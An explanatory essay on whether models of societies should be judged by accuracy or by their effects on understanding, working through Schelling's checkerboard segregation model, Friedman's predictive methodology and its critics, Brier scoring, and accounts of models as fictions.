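# Judging models of social systems: accuracy or effects on understanding

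## What it means to judge a model of a society

A model of a society is a simplified stand-in for it, such as a set of equations, a computer program or a description of an imaginary town. People use it to reason about a real city, economy or industry, which is called the model's target. Economists use models to trace the effects of a tax, epidemiologists to compare ways of slowing a disease, and planners to think about how a city might grow. Every such model leaves out most of its target, and many contain idealizations, which are assumptions the modeller knowingly makes even though they are false. Philosophers, social scientists and forecasters disagree about whether to judge a model by its accuracy or by what it does for the people who use it. The same disagreement arises in the debate over published scenarios in which AI systems cause large-scale harm.

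### Schelling's segregation model

A small model that the American economist Thomas Schelling devised in the late 1960s illustrates most of what is at issue. Many neighbourhoods in the United States were then either mostly white or mostly black. In the 2005 interview *Thomas Schelling*, he told Aaron Steelman that rampant racism was one possible explanation, but he wondered whether the same pattern could emerge among people who were not especially racist and might even prefer diversity. He wanted a mechanism simple enough to teach and found nothing suitable in the sociology journals, so he experimented by moving copper and zinc coins around a checkerboard with his twelve-year-old son.

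The fullest account is Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). Its main version works like this:

1. Take a board of 13 rows and 16 columns and scatter two kinds of counter, stars and zeros, over it at random in roughly equal numbers. Schelling's run had 138 counters, so about a third of the 208 squares stayed empty.
2. Pick a counter and look at the eight squares around it (five at an edge, three in a corner). Let *n* be the number of neighbours it has there and *s* the number of those that are of its own kind.
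3. If *s*/*n* is at least one half, the counter is content and stays.
4. If *s*/*n* is below one half, the counter is discontented and moves to the nearest empty square where at least half of its neighbours would be of its own kind.
5. Go on to the next discontented counter. Each move can make other counters content or discontented, so keep going round the board until no discontented counter remains.

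In the random starting arrangement, on average, 53 per cent of a zero's neighbours were zeros and 46 per cent of a star's were stars. Both groups were close to the half they demanded, although 25 stars and 18 zeros fell short. Schelling then moved the discontented counters, working outwards from the centre of the board, until every counter was content. Zeros now made up five-sixths of the average zero's neighbours, and stars four-fifths of the average star's. The number of counters with no neighbour of the other kind had risen from 13 to 54, about 40 per cent of all counters. When he started from the same arrangement but worked from the upper left corner, the board became even more divided, and two-thirds of the counters had no unlike neighbour. Hayes (2013) gives a similar figure for the model in general, in which families who would be happy with an even mix end up with about 80 per cent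 of their neighbours of their own race.

No counter's threshold requires that outcome. If one ignores the empty squares, a regular alternation of stars and zeros would give every counter exactly half like neighbours, and so would several other mixed patterns. The moves undo the mixture. A star that leaves a zero-heavy area leaves the remaining stars there with fewer like neighbours, and its arrival elsewhere may push a zero below its threshold. The result also depends steeply on the threshold. The ratio of like to unlike neighbours is less than 1.5 to one when counters require only about a third of their neighbours to be like them, and above four to one when they require half.

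A scenario, unlike a model, is a description of a course of events in a society, whether or not its author presents those events as likely. Schelling gave Steelman an example. A neighbourhood is 55 per cent white and 45 per cent black, and the white people living around it have no prejudice at all. More of them move in. The black residents do not mind if their share falls to 35 per cent, but at 20 per cent or so the most sensitive leave. Their leaving lowers the share further, and the neighbourhood ends up segregated although the majority never intended it. The story is not set in a particular time or place, so a reader could not check it against events.

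A forecast is a claim about what will happen that is definite enough to check, often with a probability attached. For example, William A. V. Clark, using figures up to 1999, forecasts that the index of dissimilarity between racial groups in American cities is not likely to drop much below 30. The index is the percentage of one group that would have to change neighbourhood for both groups to be spread in the same proportions everywhere. Clark also makes a conditional forecast, which is a claim about what will happen if a stated condition holds. He says that as the racial gap in family income narrows, residential integration will rise. If the gap does not narrow, that claim goes untested.

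The line between plain forecasts and conditional ones is less sharp than it looks. Boschetti, Fulton and colleagues (2012) argue in *What is a model, why people don't trust them* that every prediction is conditional on some background, and that a useful one gives likely limits rather than an exact value. For example, nobody can say exactly how warm the Australian city of Darwin will be on a given day next January, but visitors can be advised not to pack for −40 °C, provided the climate stays tropical. A plain forecast is therefore also conditional, but its author leaves most of the conditions unstated.

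### Three things called accuracy

People who call a model accurate may mean that its assumptions are true, that it fits past data, or that its predictions come out right. Schelling's model does quite differently on each. (A further matter, whether the claimed results follow from the rules at all, concerns the model alone. Hayes reports that for years researchers explored dozens of variants by simulation while proving little, until two groups of computer scientists obtained analytic results for a version close to the original.)

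A model's representational accuracy is how closely its assumptions match the target. The checkerboard appears to do badly here, since it has no rents, incomes, landlords, lenders or laws. Schelling acknowledged leaving out organized discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and conceded that his own subject might rank third behind them on grounds of civil rights and social equity. His treatment of preferences is also crude. A counter is wholly content with exactly half like neighbours but moves out if the share is just below half. *Maximizing Utility or Avoiding Losses*, a study of how people choose neighbourhoods, cites survey-based work in which gradual preferences describe people better than such thresholds do. Some households may lack the preference altogether. *Moving for Diversity or Moving for the Kids*, which followed families as they had children, found no sign that ties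 to their own group were a basic driver of immigrants' moves. However, *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model* cites accumulated findings that all the major racial and ethnic groups in multicultural settings do hold preferences about their neighbours. The central assumption therefore has some support, though its form is rougher than the evidence, and the model leaves out nearly everything else.

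The model seems to do better on past data, at least in broad outline. Schelling observed that in almost any American metropolitan area one could easily find districts that were nearly all white or nearly all black, and hardly any in which neither group exceeded about three-quarters. His checkerboards end up with a similar pattern. He claimed only this resemblance, and warned that the percentages from an artificial checkerboard probably have no numerical counterpart in a real city.

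A pattern of this kind is consistent with too many causes to identify the right one. In one run, Schelling assigned the counters a different motive, a preference for three neighbours of their own kind in the eight surrounding squares and indifference to all others. Just over 75 per cent of neighbours were alike and 38 per cent of counters had no unlike neighbour, close to the figures for the run in which the motive was to avoid being outnumbered. He concluded that one usually cannot infer individual motives from the collective pattern. *Realizing Racial and Ethnic Neighborhood Preferences* notes that many Americans say in surveys that they want some diversity, while most live chiefly among people of their own race. The checkerboard model would lead one to expect this gap, but one would also expect it if people overstate their tolerance to interviewers, or if they mean what they say but care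 more about other features of housing when they move.

The model can thus fit the pattern of segregation in American cities even if its mechanism did not produce that segregation, and many who judge the model doubt that it did. Aldana, Barak Ventura and colleagues (2025) say in *Modeling Social Systems* that most scholars attribute the segregation to long-term discrimination in policy, finance and urban development. They take the model to show that such discrimination is sufficient for segregation but not necessary, because mild preferences could have produced it in a different world.

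Predictive accuracy is the match between a model's predictions and what is observed, and the checkerboard model yields no predictions about any particular city or year. It comes closest in comparisons. Schelling thought that some of these, such as the effect of a larger or smaller minority, might carry over to the real world even though the percentages would not. A second model in the same work, which treats a neighbourhood as one bounded area, bears on the idea that white residents start to leave once a neighbourhood passes some tipping point, which people commonly put at 20 per cent black. In *Models of Segregation* (1969), the memorandum that preceded the article, Schelling found that no important break need occur at that figure, since the typical resident's tolerance does not determine the point at which each departure starts to prompt others. This finding is a reason to doubt the 20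 per cent forecast, but it does not provide a better one.

### Three kinds of effect

Judged by what it does to people, the same model makes a far stronger showing, though here too "effect" covers several things.

The first effect is on the modeller's own reasoning. Schelling told Steelman that he and his son soon got used to how the process worked and how much it changed when one group was choosier or more numerous. He also learned things he had not been looking for. When one colour was more demanding than the other, he expected it to end up much more separated. He then saw that it could not, because whenever a piece of one colour is next to a piece of the other, both have a neighbour of the opposite colour. The more demanding group did end up packed more tightly, with emptier territory around the others. He remarked that people regularly expect this result only after they have learned to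 expect it. He could learn all this without the board resembling a real city such as Chicago. Boschetti and colleagues' category of "toy models" covers such cases. The purpose of a toy model is mostly educational, and the modeller keeps a handful of components to see what each one does, setting aside the problem as a whole for the time being.

A model can also be judged by how it affects the beliefs and decisions of the people who use it. Few models in social science have influenced their readers' thinking as much as Schelling's checkerboard model. According to *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model*, most social scientists explained residential separation by housing discrimination, principally by whites, until a re-evaluation in the 1980s and 1990s. The model was critical in giving them a theoretical basis for taking preferences seriously as well. VoxEU's *Thomas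 Schelling, methodological subversive* says it continues to guide empirical research on segregation.

This change was not necessarily for the better. Aldana and colleagues write that people have misused the model to suggest that segregation is inevitable or benign, and that presenting it as the explanation of American segregation plays down systemic racism. They don't measure how common that reading is. But their objection exposes a weakness in judging a model by its effects alone, because we also need to know whether the beliefs it produces are accurate. If a model persuades people that preferences matter, that is a gain only if preferences do matter, and about as much as people now believe. Boschetti and colleagues make a related point about decisions. Anyone who chooses between two plans expects one to turn out better, so a model that informs the choice also informs a prediction, whether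 or not its maker meant it to.

The third effect is on the society itself, though it is hard to say how much effect the checkerboard has had. In *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) fear that the effect would be harmful. They argue that treating segregation as something that emerges from counters on a grid conceals the property relations and state power that produce it, and so closes off political action. They still value the model as a thought experiment that makes one mechanism visible, but add that it assumes the two groups and their preferences, which any serious study of a real city would have to explain.

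We can't say whether a model is good until we name the standard for judging it. The notebook entry *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the checkerboard an "extremely beautiful model" that offers profound insight into how individual choices add up to outcomes nobody wants, but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation in America began. These judgments are compatible because the praise is for what the model helps readers understand, while the denial is about the causes of a particular history.

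### Why societies make the choice pressing

In much of physics and engineering, the standards tend to agree because researchers can repeat an experiment and drop the models that fail. They can seldom do this with societies. Schelling could start twice from the same random board, change only the order of moves, and see how much the outcome varied, but nobody can restart Chicago from 1940. The record of successes and failures needed to settle an argument about predictive accuracy is short, and parts of it are discouraging. Aldana and colleagues cite a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict children's life outcomes and only narrowly beat a simple baseline.

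The rules of a society also change. On the board, the demand that half of one's neighbours be alike stays fixed throughout. Laws, incomes and the distinctions people draw between groups all shift within a generation, so a model that fitted one decade may fail in the next for reasons that have little to do with its original quality. People also read what others write about them, which, as Törnberg and Uitermark observe, particles do not. Residents who come to believe that their neighbourhood will tip may sell early and help it to tip. Under these conditions, a modeller often has to give up one kind of merit to get another, and must decide which one matters.

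Four positions on how to judge a model have wide support. Some people judge a model by its predictions and hold that false assumptions do no harm if those predictions match what people observe. On the fiction view, a model is an imagined system, like the people and places in a novel, and calling it false is as irrelevant as calling a novel false. Others judge a model by the understanding it gives, which its users show when they can say correctly what would happen if things were different. Under the standard of adequacy for purpose, a model is good if it serves a stated use, for stated users, in stated circumstances.

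## The view that a model is judged by its predictions

The American economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of judging a model by its predictions. Critics had long complained that economic theory rests on a false picture of people and markets. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) agreed that the picture is false but denied that this counts against the theory. Hausman (2007), in *The Philosophy of Economics*, an anthology that reprints the essay, remarks that writers on method have rarely praised it but that it remains influential.

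### Friedman's argument

Friedman thought the job of economics as a science is to predict correctly what follows from a change in circumstances. He thought most policy disputes are about such predictions. Supporters and opponents of a legal minimum wage, for example, both want workers to earn a living wage, but they disagree about how many people will lose their jobs. He also counted a claim about the past as a prediction if the economist does not yet know whether it is true. If a hypothesis implies that something happened in 1906, searching the records to find out whether it did is a fair test.

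He then argued that any theory worth having must have false assumptions. An important hypothesis explains a great deal with very little. It yields correct predictions from only a few of the many factors present, so it must be false as a description because it ignores the rest. (He added in a note that unrealistic assumptions do not guarantee an important theory.) Assumptions should therefore be judged by whether they are good enough approximations for the purpose at hand, not by whether they are realistic. The only way to find out is to check whether the theory's predictions are correct, so testing the assumptions is the same as testing the predictions.

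Friedman's first illustration comes from physics. In a vacuum, a body dropped from rest falls a distance *s* = ½*gt*² in *t* seconds, where *g* is about 32 feet per second per second. Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch, and Friedman thought it foolish to ask, by itself, whether 15 is close enough to zero. It is close enough for a compact ball dropped from a roof, since the formula gives very nearly the right time, but not for a feather. The formula also works poorly for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, although the air up there is thinner, because the ball reaches its top speed long before it lands. Anyone who tested the formula by its supposed assumption of a vacuum would wrongly trust it more at 30,000 feet than on the roof.

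Friedman made up an example to resemble hypotheses in social science. Suppose that the leaves on a tree are positioned as if each one were trying to get as much sunlight as it could, knew the relevant physics, and could move instantly to any free spot. Leaves should then be denser on the south side of a tree than on the north, but less so, or not at all, on a northern slope. Observation supports this prediction. Leaves do not deliberate or know physics, but the hypothesis is only about their density. Friedman granted that the usual explanation, that leaves grow better where there is more sun, is more attractive. He thought this was because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived many other tests, not because it is more realistic.

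An expert billiard player makes his shots as if he knew the formulas for the best paths of the balls, judged the angles exactly by eye and did the calculations instantly. Nobody believes that he does this, but he would not be an expert unless he could somehow reach much the same result. If asked how he does it, he may say that he just figures it out, and he may also rub a rabbit's foot for luck.

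Friedman extended this argument to business firms, which he said behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their product and expanded each activity until one more unit would add as much to cost as to revenue. Managers don't actually make this calculation, but a firm that strays far from the most profitable course tends to lose money and close, so the surviving firms will behave as if their managers had made it. He gave more weight to the hypothesis's long record of use without contradiction than to this survival argument, though he admitted that the record is extremely hard to document. He was unimpressed by managers' own accounts of how they set prices, and compared the economists who collected them to someone who tests theories of longevity by asking octogenarians why they have lived so long.

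### What "as if" can mean

Friedman's examples all use the words "as if", but they are not all the same kind of claim, and evidence that would refute one may not count against another. *Three kinds of 'as-if' claims* (Lehtinen 2013) classifies these claims.

When Friedman says that a ball falls as if in a vacuum, he means that air resistance is real but too weak to matter in this case. Facts about the air are relevant because the claim is true only if conditions are close enough to a vacuum for an object of that shape and density.

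The claims about leaves and billiard players attribute thoughts to things or people that do not have them. In these cases the falsehood is harmless, because a botanist who proved that leaves cannot think would learn nothing about where they grow.

An economist may also say that people behave as if they optimize without believing that people even act that way. The reasoning is that the model's result for the whole market would hold even if individuals behaved somewhat differently. Lehtinen's remaining kind of as-if claim is non-committal. A theorist may say that Eve chooses as if she were maximizing a certain quantity but decline to say what goes on in her head.

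Lehtinen is inclined to read Friedman's claim about firms like the one about billiards, as a claim that firms' behaviour really is close to what would maximize profit, because the argument from survival makes sense only as support for that. He hesitates to rule out the other reading, that only the market result matters. The choice affects what would count as evidence. On the first reading, a study that found firms regularly passing up profit would be evidence against Friedman. On the second, his defenders would still have to show that prices and quantities come out the same when firms behave that way.

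The comparison with billiards also fails in an important respect. Anyone can see whether a ball drops into the pocket, but Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, objected in a short 1963 paper, reprinted in Hausman's anthology, that nobody has ever observed whether firms are at their most profitable position. An observer would have to work out what that position is, and could do so no better than the firm. Simon thought the argument from survival did not help, because it too requires someone to identify the firms that maximize. The economist Gary Becker, whom Lehtinen quotes, thought it easy to find counterexamples to that argument and took it to show only that irrational firms also have budgets.

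### Two objections and how Friedman might answer them

*'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory* (Musgrave, 1981) argues that Friedman's position comes from a failure to distinguish three types of assumption. A negligibility assumption is that some factor has a negligible effect on the phenomenon being studied. A domain assumption specifies where the theory applies. A heuristic assumption only simplifies the development of the theory.

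The same sentence can express any of these three kinds of assumption. An economist who writes "assume there is no foreign trade" may mean that trade is too small to affect the result, that her theory covers only economies without trade, or that she will work out the simple case now and add trade later. Suppose someone applies the theory to the Netherlands, which trades a great deal. If she meant that trade is negligible, her predictions will probably be poor. If she was limiting the theory's domain, she has made no claim about the Netherlands. If she was only simplifying, her predictions will not be ready until she adds trade. Friedman's remark that more significant theories have more unrealistic assumptions is badly wrong about domain assumptions, because a theory whose domain contains no real economy makes no predictions about real economies.

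Friedman held that a theory includes a statement of the conditions under which it works, which scientists extend and revise as they gain experience. People can learn that air is negligible for a ball but not for a feather by dropping both. But someone who must decide whether air matters before the drop needs another guide. Simon offered a principle of continuity, under which the conclusions will be approximately correct if real conditions are close enough to the assumptions. This is difficult to apply to a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, where the air pressure is closer to zero but the prediction is worse because the ball's speed also matters. Knowing which departures from an assumption are important requires some understanding of the mechanism, which Friedman's test alone does not provide.

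Hausman's own essay in the anthology, *Why Look Under the Hood?*, develops this into an objection that holds even if prediction is the only goal. He compares an argument he finds in Friedman with one about used cars. The first argument is that a good hypothesis predicts well the things it is meant to explain, so the only test of a hypothesis is whether it does this, and anything else about it, including the truth of its assumptions, is irrelevant. The second is that a good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably, so the only test is to drive it, and nothing a mechanic finds under the hood is relevant. No buyer would accept the second argument, because a test drive samples only a small part of the future performance that the buyer cares about.

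A model's record is likewise only a sample of its predictions. An economist who could check all of a theory's predictions, past and future, would not need to examine its assumptions, but would not need the theory either, because people use theories to guide them where they do not yet know the answer. The mechanic's advice is most useful when the buyer plans to drive somewhere new or when the car has broken down. Governments often consult models in similar circumstances, when they are considering changing a law or a tax and the existing record comes from before the change.

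Hausman does not demand that every assumption be true. Some false assumptions matter little, just as a broken air-conditioner hardly matters in Alaska, and he thinks it does little harm to assume that grain is infinitely divisible. He also allows that checking a model's assumptions is less urgent when the model has a long record of good performance. Friedman's position was also less strict than his slogans. He wrote that a hypothesis that successfully predicts how a market behaves will not necessarily predict whether a court will find evidence of a conspiracy among the sellers. He accepted that people must sometimes judge a hypothesis before any satisfactory test is possible, and that interviews with businessmen may suggest how to repair a theory that has failed. Hausman calls this last concession sensible but inconsistent with Friedman's own position. They still disagree about how much weight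 evidence about assumptions deserves, and Hausman has the better case when a model will be used in new conditions.

### Predictions against good stories

More recently, the sociologist Duncan Watts made the case for prediction in social science because he worried about explanations that merely sound true, whereas Friedman was defending theories that sounded false.

In *Common Sense and Sociological Explanations* (2014), Watts argued that sociologists often confuse making an action understandable with identifying its cause. A reader who can imagine wanting what the people in an account wanted will feel that the account explains what they did. That feeling is weak evidence for the explanation, because the writer already knew the outcome and could have found motives to fit the opposite one just as easily. Watts proposed judging explanations by their predictions, above all out of sample, on cases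 that weren't used to construct them. He expected the explanations that passed this test to be less satisfying as stories.

Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to explain why a successful prediction should count for more than an equally good fit to known facts. *State of the field*, a survey of the question, reports that even mild versions of the claim have proved difficult to defend, and that historians disagree about whether the scientists in the standard examples gave new predictions any special credit. Watts's argument does not require a general answer, only the modest point that someone who knows the outcome has more room to adjust the story, knowingly or not, than someone who does not.

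In *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (2017), Jake Hofman, Amit Sharma and Watts showed that researchers can seem to succeed or fail at answering the same question, such as how widely a message will spread on Twitter, depending on the measure they choose and the messages they leave out. If one message in a thousand spreads widely, a program that always answers "no" is right 99.9 per cent of the time but never identifies a message that spreads widely. Hofman and his colleagues also warned that some social outcomes may be partly a matter of chance, so that even the best possible model would predict them poorly. A low score is then weak evidence against an explanation until someone has estimated the highest possible score.

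They regarded accuracy and intelligibility as complements, and a larger group including Hofman and Watts developed this view into a research programme in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (2021). Much social science estimates the effect of one factor without testing how well the whole model predicts outcomes, while much machine learning predicts outcomes well only as long as conditions stay the same. The group called for more work that predicts outcomes after an intervention or in a changed setting. This would test models in the conditions that worried Hausman, though researchers can run such a test only where somebody has already made the change.

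The psychologist Nicholas Thompson and the philosopher Patrick Derr made a stronger claim in *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (2009), that a theory explains exactly as much as it predicts. They were replying to the modeller Joshua Epstein, who had listed many reasons for modelling other than prediction and had denied that explanation implies prediction. Epstein argued that plate tectonics explains earthquakes although nobody can predict when the next will strike, that electrostatics explains lightning but does not predict the next bolt, and that evolution explains new species but does not predict next year's strain of flu. Thompson and Derr answered that plate tectonics explains roughly where earthquakes occur because it predicts that, but does not explain why an earthquake of a given strength came on a given day because it could not have predicted it.

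Thompson and Derr tried to show that even Schelling's model makes a prediction. In their example, a town assigns homes at random, and unhappy families return to the pool for another random assignment. Families who mind only being isolated will move until the town has sorted itself, and then stay put. Families who want to live among their own kind will keep leaving mixed streets and landing in others. Integrated neighbourhoods should therefore contain many intolerant people trying to leave, and segregated ones many tolerant people. Thompson and Derr said that they were not sociologists and only suspected that research would confirm this. The prediction also depends on their lottery. In the version that Schelling ran on his board, a discontented counter moves straight to a square that satisfies it, so the repeated moving need not occur. Still, a survey of real neighbourhoods could refute the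 prediction, and most admirers of the model have not offered one that can be tested in this way.

Troitzsch (2009), in *Not All Explanations Predict Satisfactorily, and Not All Good Predictions Explain*, thought that the two sides were using "predict" in different senses. A good explanation always makes it possible to predict what kinds of behaviour a system of that sort can show. It need not make it possible to predict a particular system's state next month, because that also requires detailed knowledge of its present state. In a simulated stock market, the modeller can inspect the beliefs and intentions of every software trader and so explain or foresee a crash, but nobody can give a model those of every real broker. Sometimes people learn that the conditions for an event were in place only when it happens.

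Troitzsch's other example counts against the idea that a good prediction is enough. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses very precisely from a model that we now know is wrong. It was an excellent model of eclipses by Friedman's standard, but by Hausman's it needed inspection before anyone used it for anything else.

Judging models by their predictions may not settle everything, but it can keep a field from rewarding modellers for something else. Edmonds (2010), in *Bootstrapping Knowledge About Social Phenomena Using Simulation Models*, compares the development of social simulations to evolution. If modellers take up the models that are most fun to play with, the field will, over time, produce models that are fun to play with. He wants modellers to select for fit with evidence instead, starting where data are plentiful, such as in forecasting the final result of an election when 30 per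 cent of the results are in. He would still use simple analogies to train intuition, but would treat them as "personal" rather than "scientific" knowledge.

### How to score a prediction

Selecting models by their predictions requires a way to measure how good each prediction was. This is difficult when the prediction is a probability, because a forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain is not necessarily wrong if it stays dry.

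One standard is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives a probability of 0.7 happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many forecasts, and calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who gives a 0.3 probability of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

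The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also takes account of how informative the forecasts are. For each forecast, take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap between them and average over all forecasts:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. The person who says 0.3 every day scores 0.21. Suppose a rival can identify half the days as certain to be dry. She says 0 for those days and 0.6 for the rest, and it rains on 60 per cent of the rest. She is equally well calibrated, but she scores 0.12.

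Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.9 to an event that happens and 0.7 to one that does not. The penalty is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for the first forecast and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 for the second, for an average of 0.25. Someone who said 0.5 both times would get the same average. Squaring penalizes confident misses heavily, and here one miss cancels the whole benefit of a very good forecast. Two forecasts are almost no evidence of who is the better forecaster.

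The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best score she can expect by stating what she really believes. Suppose that she believes the probability is *q* and announces *p*. She thinks that she will pay (1 − *p*)² with probability *q* and *p*² with probability 1 − *q*. Added together, these come to

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

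She cannot change the last term, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when *p* = *q*. A rule that used the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome would reward her for exaggerating. If she believed the probability was 0.7 and said so, her expected penalty would be 0.42, but if she claimed to be certain, it would be only 0.30. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises her expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30.

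This holds for someone who wants the lowest expected score. In a contest where only one of hundreds of entrants wins a prize, extreme forecasts may give a better chance of winning. Scores can also be compared only on the same questions, because anyone can score well when forecasting whether it will rain in a desert. Friedman had made much the same point about the falling ball when he said that whether an error is large depends partly on how well the best alternative does.

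### What nobody can score

Many claims about societies are never scored for accuracy, some because they are too vague. "Tensions will grow" gives no date and no way to test it. Even a technical term may not help, since economists can always argue that the unemployment they observed was not really involuntary. The methodologist Wade Hands, who makes this point in Hausman's anthology, adds that many economic models predict only a direction, such as whether a price will rise, fall or stay the same. Predicting the direction correctly is a very easy test, since anyone guessing between up and down would often pass it too.

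Other claims depend on a condition that never occurs, as may happen with Clark's conditional forecast about integration. Nobody can score even a good forecast of a policy's effects if the policy is rejected. Friedman hoped history would supply enough accidental experiments, and sometimes it does. He thought great inflations had tested the link between money and prices about as well as a laboratory could. But he admitted that economists seldom discard a failed hypothesis for good when they have to rely on such evidence.

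The last case is a catastrophe that leaves nobody to check the forecast. Suppose that two people forecast whether a nuclear war will kill everyone this century. One believes that the probability is 0.05 and says so, and the other says 0. If the war happens, no one computes their scores. If it does not, the first forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.0025 and the other gets a perfect 0. Whenever anyone is left to score a forecast of *p*, the outcome is 0 and the score is *p*², which is lowest at *p* = 0. The Brier score is therefore no longer proper for this question, and a forecaster who cares about her record should forecast 0, whatever she believes.

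## The view that models are fictions

The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger published *The Philosophy of "As If"* in 1911, four decades before Friedman wrote that firms behave as if they maximized profit. Vaihinger distinguished hypotheses from fictions. As Suárez explains in *Scientific Fictions as Rules of Inference*, a hypothesis is a claim that its proponents tentatively take to be true and that experience can verify directly. A fiction is a description that its users know to be false but keep because they cannot reason as well without it. Some fictions, such as a frictionless table, contradict only experience, while others contradict themselves. Physicists who study heat, for example, use the idea of an infinitely slow change, and Frigg (2010) points out in *Fiction in Science* that such a change is not a change at all.

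The same model may be a fiction to one person and a hypothesis to another. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell used mechanical models of the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, to develop his theory of electromagnetism, though he doubted that the ether existed. His successors at Cambridge believed in it. Both could do the same calculations, because these required confidence only in the equations. People can also misjudge whether a model is a fiction or a hypothesis. Vaihinger classed the atom as a fiction, which hardly anyone would do now.

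Suárez thinks a scientific fiction is useful when it lets people quickly draw conclusions that they could otherwise draw only arbitrarily or not at all. Astronomers, for example, treat a star as an isolated and perfectly round ball of gas, 70 per cent hydrogen and 30 per cent helium like the sun. They know this is false, but it lets them use the light from a star's surface to work out what happens inside. Unlike a novelist's fiction, a scientific one must also, in Suárez's view, lead to at least some conclusions that observation can test. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom as a sponge of positive charge dotted with electrons failed such a test in 1909. Ernest Rutherford's collaborators fired heavy particles at gold foil, and about one in 20,000 was deflected sharply, which a diffuse sponge could not have done. Friedman would have counted this against the model, but Suárez also credits the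 model with helping Rutherford see which assumption was defective.

He thinks it is proper for scientists to forget often, while they work, that their models are fictions, because they need to reason about the model as they would about the real thing. This is more worrying in the study of societies, where experiments seldom correct anyone who forgets for too long. Aldana and colleagues complain about readers who mistook the checkerboard model for the history of American segregation.

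### Models as make-believe

Frigg uses "fiction" in the sense that applies to novels, whose readers should imagine what the text describes instead of taking it as a report. Falsehood does not make a text fiction, since historical novels contain many facts and a mistaken news report is still a news report. Frigg holds that most scientific models are imagined systems of the same kind as the people and places in novels. A physicist who calculates the earth's orbit asks us to consider two perfect spheres that attract each other and interact with nothing else. An economist asks us to consider two perfectly rational agents who exchange two goods without money.

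Frigg uses the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe to explain how anyone can be right or wrong about such things. Suppose some children in a wood agree that tree stumps are bears. Walton calls the stumps props and the agreement a principle of generation, which is a rule that determines what the players should imagine when there is a prop. If there is a stump behind a bush, it is true in the game that a bear is there, even if no child has noticed the stump. Further rules can make more things true in the game. For example, if bears in the game are like real bears, the one behind the bush is dangerous.

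The text of a novel or a model is also a prop, and Frigg gives this definition:

A claim *p* is fictional in a work *w* if and only if the text of *w*, together with its principles of generation, prescribes imagining *p*.

In a model, the principles that generate further truths are logic, mathematics and whatever laws the modeller takes for granted. Schelling's text states the rule for moving the counters, but the sharp division of the board that results is an implied truth, which he had to discover. On this account, the computer scientists who later proved results about a similar model were discovering what was already true in the fiction. Schelling got different percentages when he moved the counters in a different order, so a text that did not specify the order would make no exact percentage true in the model.

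The reader's imagination therefore has limits. The philosopher Gregory Currie, who otherwise criticizes the view, remarks in *Models as fictions, fictions as models* (2016) that a reader who imagines Anna Karenina as a Martian in disguise is no longer engaging with Tolstoy's novel. Similarly, someone who imagines deeply irrational agents while using a standard economic model has begun using a different model.

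The account so far covers only what is true in the model. For the model to represent something real, Frigg requires that it denote its target and come with a key that translates facts about the model into claims about the target. On his example, a map of north London, a yellow line 4.5 centimetres long joins the symbols for two stations, and the key translates this into the claim that a main road about a kilometre long joins the stations. Frigg calls these "claims" because they may be false. If the mapmaker forgot the road, the map still represents London but misrepresents it. A representation is faithful only if all the claims are true.

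Scientific models rarely come with a written key. Frigg describes one for models that push some property to an extreme, such as a model of a spinning top on a frictionless surface. Real surfaces must, in principle, be able to be made smoother and smoother, and as they get smoother, the motion of a real top must get closer to the motion in the model. This is close to Simon's principle of continuity and just as hard to apply.

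The right key for the checkerboard is harder to identify, because Schelling did not want its percentages applied to real cities. A looser key might translate "mild preferences produce sharp separation" into "mild preferences can contribute to sharp separation in cities". That claim is true or false, but checking it is much harder than measuring a road.

### Comparing a city with something that does not exist

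Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Models and Fictions in Science*, observes that modellers treat their systems as imagined concrete things, which would be located in space and have causes and effects if they existed. Modellers compare these imagined systems with real ones casually, much as readers of *Animal Farm* saw that its events were like those in Soviet Russia. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, for example, thought the outcomes of some computer simulations of repeated cooperation and betrayal resembled behaviour in the trenches of the First World War.

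From outside the practice, this is puzzling. It is unclear how something that does not exist can be similar to anything, and unclear why studying it should teach people so much about what does exist. Godfrey-Smith thinks that novels hardly raise the second problem because people learn comparatively little about the world from them. He considers three solutions:

- Models may be abstract objects, like numbers. They can then share only a formal structure with their targets, since an abstract object cannot be poor or live next door to anyone.
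- The comparison may be between properties, as Frigg proposes. To say that real rabbits behave like those in a model is to say that the properties the text attributes to its rabbits are similar to those of the real ones. Godfrey-Smith replies that many of these properties belong to nothing at all, and he is not sure that a property nothing has is less mysterious than an object that does not exist.
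- Talk of imagined systems may only be a psychological aid to working out conditionals, such as what a city would do if it were like the checkerboard. But people usually know that no such city exists, so it still needs explaining why the conditional is useful.

He does not choose between them. He also points out that some models could not exist even in principle. Biologists often imagine an infinite population that mates at random, so that every potential mate is equally likely. The probabilities of all the potential mates should add up to one, but they add up to zero if each is zero, and to infinity if each is any larger. A biologist can say that she means a very large finite population, but then some of her mathematics is only approximately right.

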